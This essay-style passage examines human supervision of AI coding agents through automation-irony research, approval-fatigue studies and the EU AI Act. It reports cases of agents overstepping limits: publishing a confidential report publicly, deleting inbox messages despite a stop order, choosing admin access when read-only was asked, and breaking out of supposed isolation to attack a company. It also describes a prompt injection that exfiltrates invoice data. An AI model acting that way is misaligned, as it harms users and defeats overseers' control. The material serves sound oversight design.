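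Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

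Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. A coding agent is in some ways easier to supervise than a plant or an aircraft, because it can usually wait for an answer and its supervisor can often restore earlier versions of the files.

There is little evidence on whether people who work with AI lose their skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop.

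*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students with coding agents did better at completing the initial task but understood the code less well. This is closer to another of Bainbridge's concerns, that the first people to supervise an automated system rely on skills they gained by doing the work by hand, which later generations may never acquire.

### Which work to hand over

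Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, based a rule for deciding what to automate on Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based tasks are the easiest to automate, if the sensors are reliable and there is little uncertainty. An autopilot holds altitude better than a pilot because it measures each error and corrects it without getting tired. In rule-based work, a computer follows a procedure more consistently than a person, but it may choose the wrong procedure or plan a route without knowing about an accident on the road. Cummings saw rule-based work as a good place for people and computers to work together.

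She thought people had the greatest advantage in knowledge-based work and in a fourth category she added, expertise. People gain expertise by using their knowledge in widely varied and uncertain conditions. A pilot who has dealt with many system failures is therefore more of an expert than one who has flown as many hours without any.

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, went further, arguing that machine learning cannot reason from context, as unfamiliar situations require. She described a crash between a driverless shuttle and a lorry slowly reversing towards it. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would have done, but the shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse. Cummings expected that, for the foreseeable future, such systems would be unable to make even simple alternative plans.

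That prediction has not held for software work. AI agents now find faults in unfamiliar programs and change their plans when an approach fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the attempt. Unlike the shuttle, the agent had an alternative plan, but that plan did not account for the reason for keeping the report inside the company.

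The kind of thinking a task requires is therefore no longer a good guide to what an agent can do, but Cummings's attention to uncertainty is still useful. When an agent repairs a program, tests can quickly show whether the repair works, but when it handles a confidential report, nothing on the computer may mark the report as confidential. For each task, a designer can ask whether the agent has the information it needs to choose the right action, how soon an error would show, and whether anyone could undo it. Reformatting 400 files that have tests and stored versions needs little supervision, even though it is a lot of work. Sending one email to a customer is easy but may need more supervision, because nobody can reliably take it back.

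Developers can also choose to limit an agent's autonomy, however capable it is, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out. One reason to keep some work for people is that they become experts by handling unfamiliar problems, and they lose that experience if agents handle all of them.

### What the supervisor must be able to stop

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instructions were only text for a language model to interpret. A reliable stop has to work through ordinary software that the agent cannot change. That software should end the agent's process, withdraw its passwords and cancel anything it has started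 or scheduled, including other agents.

Some actions happen too fast for a person to stop. If an agent deletes 50 files a second and its supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice and react, a thousand files are gone. Bainbridge wrote that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. When an agent deletes files, software can move them to a folder that the agent cannot empty.

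Stopping an agent can also do harm. Bainbridge distinguished processes that operators can simply shut down from those they have to stabilise, such as an aircraft in flight. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old database and some in the new one. To prevent this, the designer can keep the old database complete and in use until someone has checked the new one.

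Supervisors can also wrongly believe that they have contained their agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposedly isolated, but METR's investigation found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

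Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that work as people imagine it always differs from work as it actually happens. They were writing about human work, but the distinction also applies to AI agents. An agent's settings show only what someone intended it to connect to, so a supervisor needs evidence from outside the agent, such as a record of network traffic, to see what it is actually connected to. It also helps to have the agent's limits checked by someone who did not design them.

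### What to show at each level

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example of a harmful permission request that looks harmless. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so the problem shows only in the file's history.

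The abstraction hierarchy can help a designer decide what to display beside such a request. Hossain and colleagues did not use it, so this use extends Rasmussen's scheme. Here the hierarchy describes the agent's work, not its neural network.

| Level | What to show | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | The operator's instruction and its limits, word for word | Send the auditor summary totals only |
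| Abstract function | Where information came from and where it will go | Raw invoice rows, copied into the report, will go to the auditor |
| Generalised function | The plan and the current stage | Check, summarise, send; now at "send" |
| Physical function | The exact action, the permissions in force and whether anyone can undo it | Send an email with an attachment; cannot be undone |
| Physical form | The files, accounts and machines involved | report.csv, the auditor's address |

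A conventional request shows mainly the bottom two rows, but the supervisor can see the problem only by comparing the top two. Showing the current permissions also helps prevent mode confusion about what an earlier click approved.

This information should come from software that records the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account. In Hossain and colleagues' system, a new file inherits the history of every file that the agent read to make it. This is cautious, because the agent may not have used them all. A file of correct totals has the raw rows in its history, just as a copy of those rows would, so the display has to show whether the agent copied the rows or added them up. If part of the history is missing, the display shows the gap and does not treat the file as safe.

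### Why people stop reading requests

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so approving them without reading is a rule that nearly always works. The request becomes what Rasmussen calls a sign, a cue that triggers a familiar action, in this case clicking to approve.

The wording of an approval request often doesn't show people what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the study's 290 problem reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the request had not made the effects clear.

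Anthropic tested the attention of 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to just 89.6%.

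Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would block safe ones. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with the click becoming a habit. Attackers could exploit this habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

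People examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference may be that a plan contains more to disagree with, but it also gives the user a purpose and a sequence of steps to think about.

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting a request, with 20 of their 80 volunteers seeing each one. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

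| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last version of the request showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the user still had to compare it with the instruction. This makes the request a symbol in Rasmussen's sense, which is information to reason with.

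Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of organising those facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the last version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. People are also likely to be less alert in ordinary work, because unsafe requests are much rarer there than in this experiment.

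### When the agent must ask

People can reduce the number of approval requests by setting some rules in advance. Yan studied this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The share of overreaching actions this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action separately.

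The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 themselves. The study shows that letting people write rules offers little protection if most of the rules postpone the decision. It does not show why this group approved more, because Yan compared complete designs.

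Software practitioners say they read some permission requests more carefully than others. Of the 107 who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are self-reports, and people may overestimate how carefully they read.

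Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

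Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions does not measure how many problems people missed. People who turn off approval requests also have to interrupt to make corrections they could previously have made by refusing a request. The figures cover one company's product, used mostly for software engineering.

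The agent can also decide when to stop. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments, so a designer should not leave the decision entirely to the agent. Ordinary software should make it wait for a person before any action that:

- nobody can undo at a reasonable cost;
- sends money or information outside the limits the operator has set;
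- gives the agent or another program more access.

Anthropic gives an example of the last kind, in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data and it chose a role with full administrative control. The agent should also ask when its instructions conflict and before departing from an approved plan. It can take other actions without asking and record them for later review.

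Salerno and colleagues recommend that users who say "no" to an agent's request be able to specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. If a supervisor refuses to let an agent publish a report on one public site, the agent may try another. If the supervisor can rule out publishing altogether, the software can block every public site it recognises.

### Dividing the supervisor's time

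*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a simulated reviewer who gets tired to show that sending more requests to a person can make the result less safe. Even without fatigue, a supervisor's time is limited.

Suppose a company's agents make 200 requests a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the supervisor has 100 minutes a day for review. The supervisor can read all 200 quickly, or have a filter select 20 to read carefully.

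| | Read everything | Read the filtered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests read | 200 | 20 |
| Time for each | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Harmful requests that reach the supervisor | 10 | 8 |
| Share of these that the supervisor catches | 60% | 90% |
| Harmful requests caught, on average | 6 | 7.2 |

The filter passes 80% of the harmful requests to the supervisor, who catches 90% of those, so together they catch 72%:

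0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

To match the 60% from reading everything, the filter would have to pass at least two-thirds of the harmful requests (0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.67). If careful reading caught only 75% instead of 90%, the filter would have to pass at least 80%.

These averages don't show which requests get through. A hurried person may miss different ones each day, but a filter is likely to keep missing the same kind, and an attacker may learn which kind. The company can reduce this risk by sending the supervisor every request that could do serious damage, regardless of the filter's result.

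The company also has to measure how many harmful requests the filter misses. In this example, two remain among the 180 requests that nobody reads. A random check of 20 of those would miss both about 79% of the time, so one day's check proves little. A quicker method is to run recorded harmful requests through the filter and count how many it passes on. The recordings should come from real work where possible, because an agent that recognised a test may have acted differently.

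### Keeping the supervisor practised

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems with the information available. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to provide intelligence. She also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

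Bainbridge's examples don't include AI agents, but people who supervise agents can use the same methods. They can do some of the agent's tasks themselves each week, including difficult ones. They can also sketch their own plan before reading the agent's, which makes an odd step easier to notice. A team can replay recorded failures in a copy of the system, where the supervisor has to find the fault, stop the agent and finish the task by hand. These exercises don't interfere with real work, so they avoid the problem of trust.

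Even a practised supervisor who hasn't been following a task needs to catch up if it has been running for hours. If catching up takes 15 minutes of reading, it must be possible to pause the agent's work safely for that long. Otherwise, the supervisor has to follow the task as it happens.

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may require the most operator training, because they seldom need a person and so their operators get little practice at work. A manager who sees few failures may want to cut that training. If a company will not pay to keep its operators able to take over, it should design the agent to stop safely and limit it to tasks that can wait for an expert.

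### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. How the Act applies depends on what a system is used for, and it does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not ordinary coding agents.

The provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

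- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

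These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

Whether a company can meet the demand for understanding depends on what "understand" means. The Act refers to *relevant* capacities and limitations, which suggests a more practical standard than explaining how the neural network reached each result, something nobody can do at present. If a recruitment system often misreads foreign qualifications, its overseer should know this and be able to recognise an application where it might matter. A prediction test can show whether overseers have this knowledge.

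In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73% of practitioners said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the people interviewed described partial or no understanding. Although the survey and interviews involved different people, the gap is a reason to test people's understanding rather than rely on their own ratings of it.

The standard is harder to meet if the system keeps changing. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They also found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. European standards bodies were still drafting the standard on human oversight and aimed to finish by the end of the year.

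A provider could formally meet some of these duties by adding an override button and a warning about over-reliance. But a recruiter who has 30 seconds for each of 200 rejected applications will seldom find a reason to press the button. Effective oversight also requires the employer to give the recruiter enough time and information to disagree with the system.
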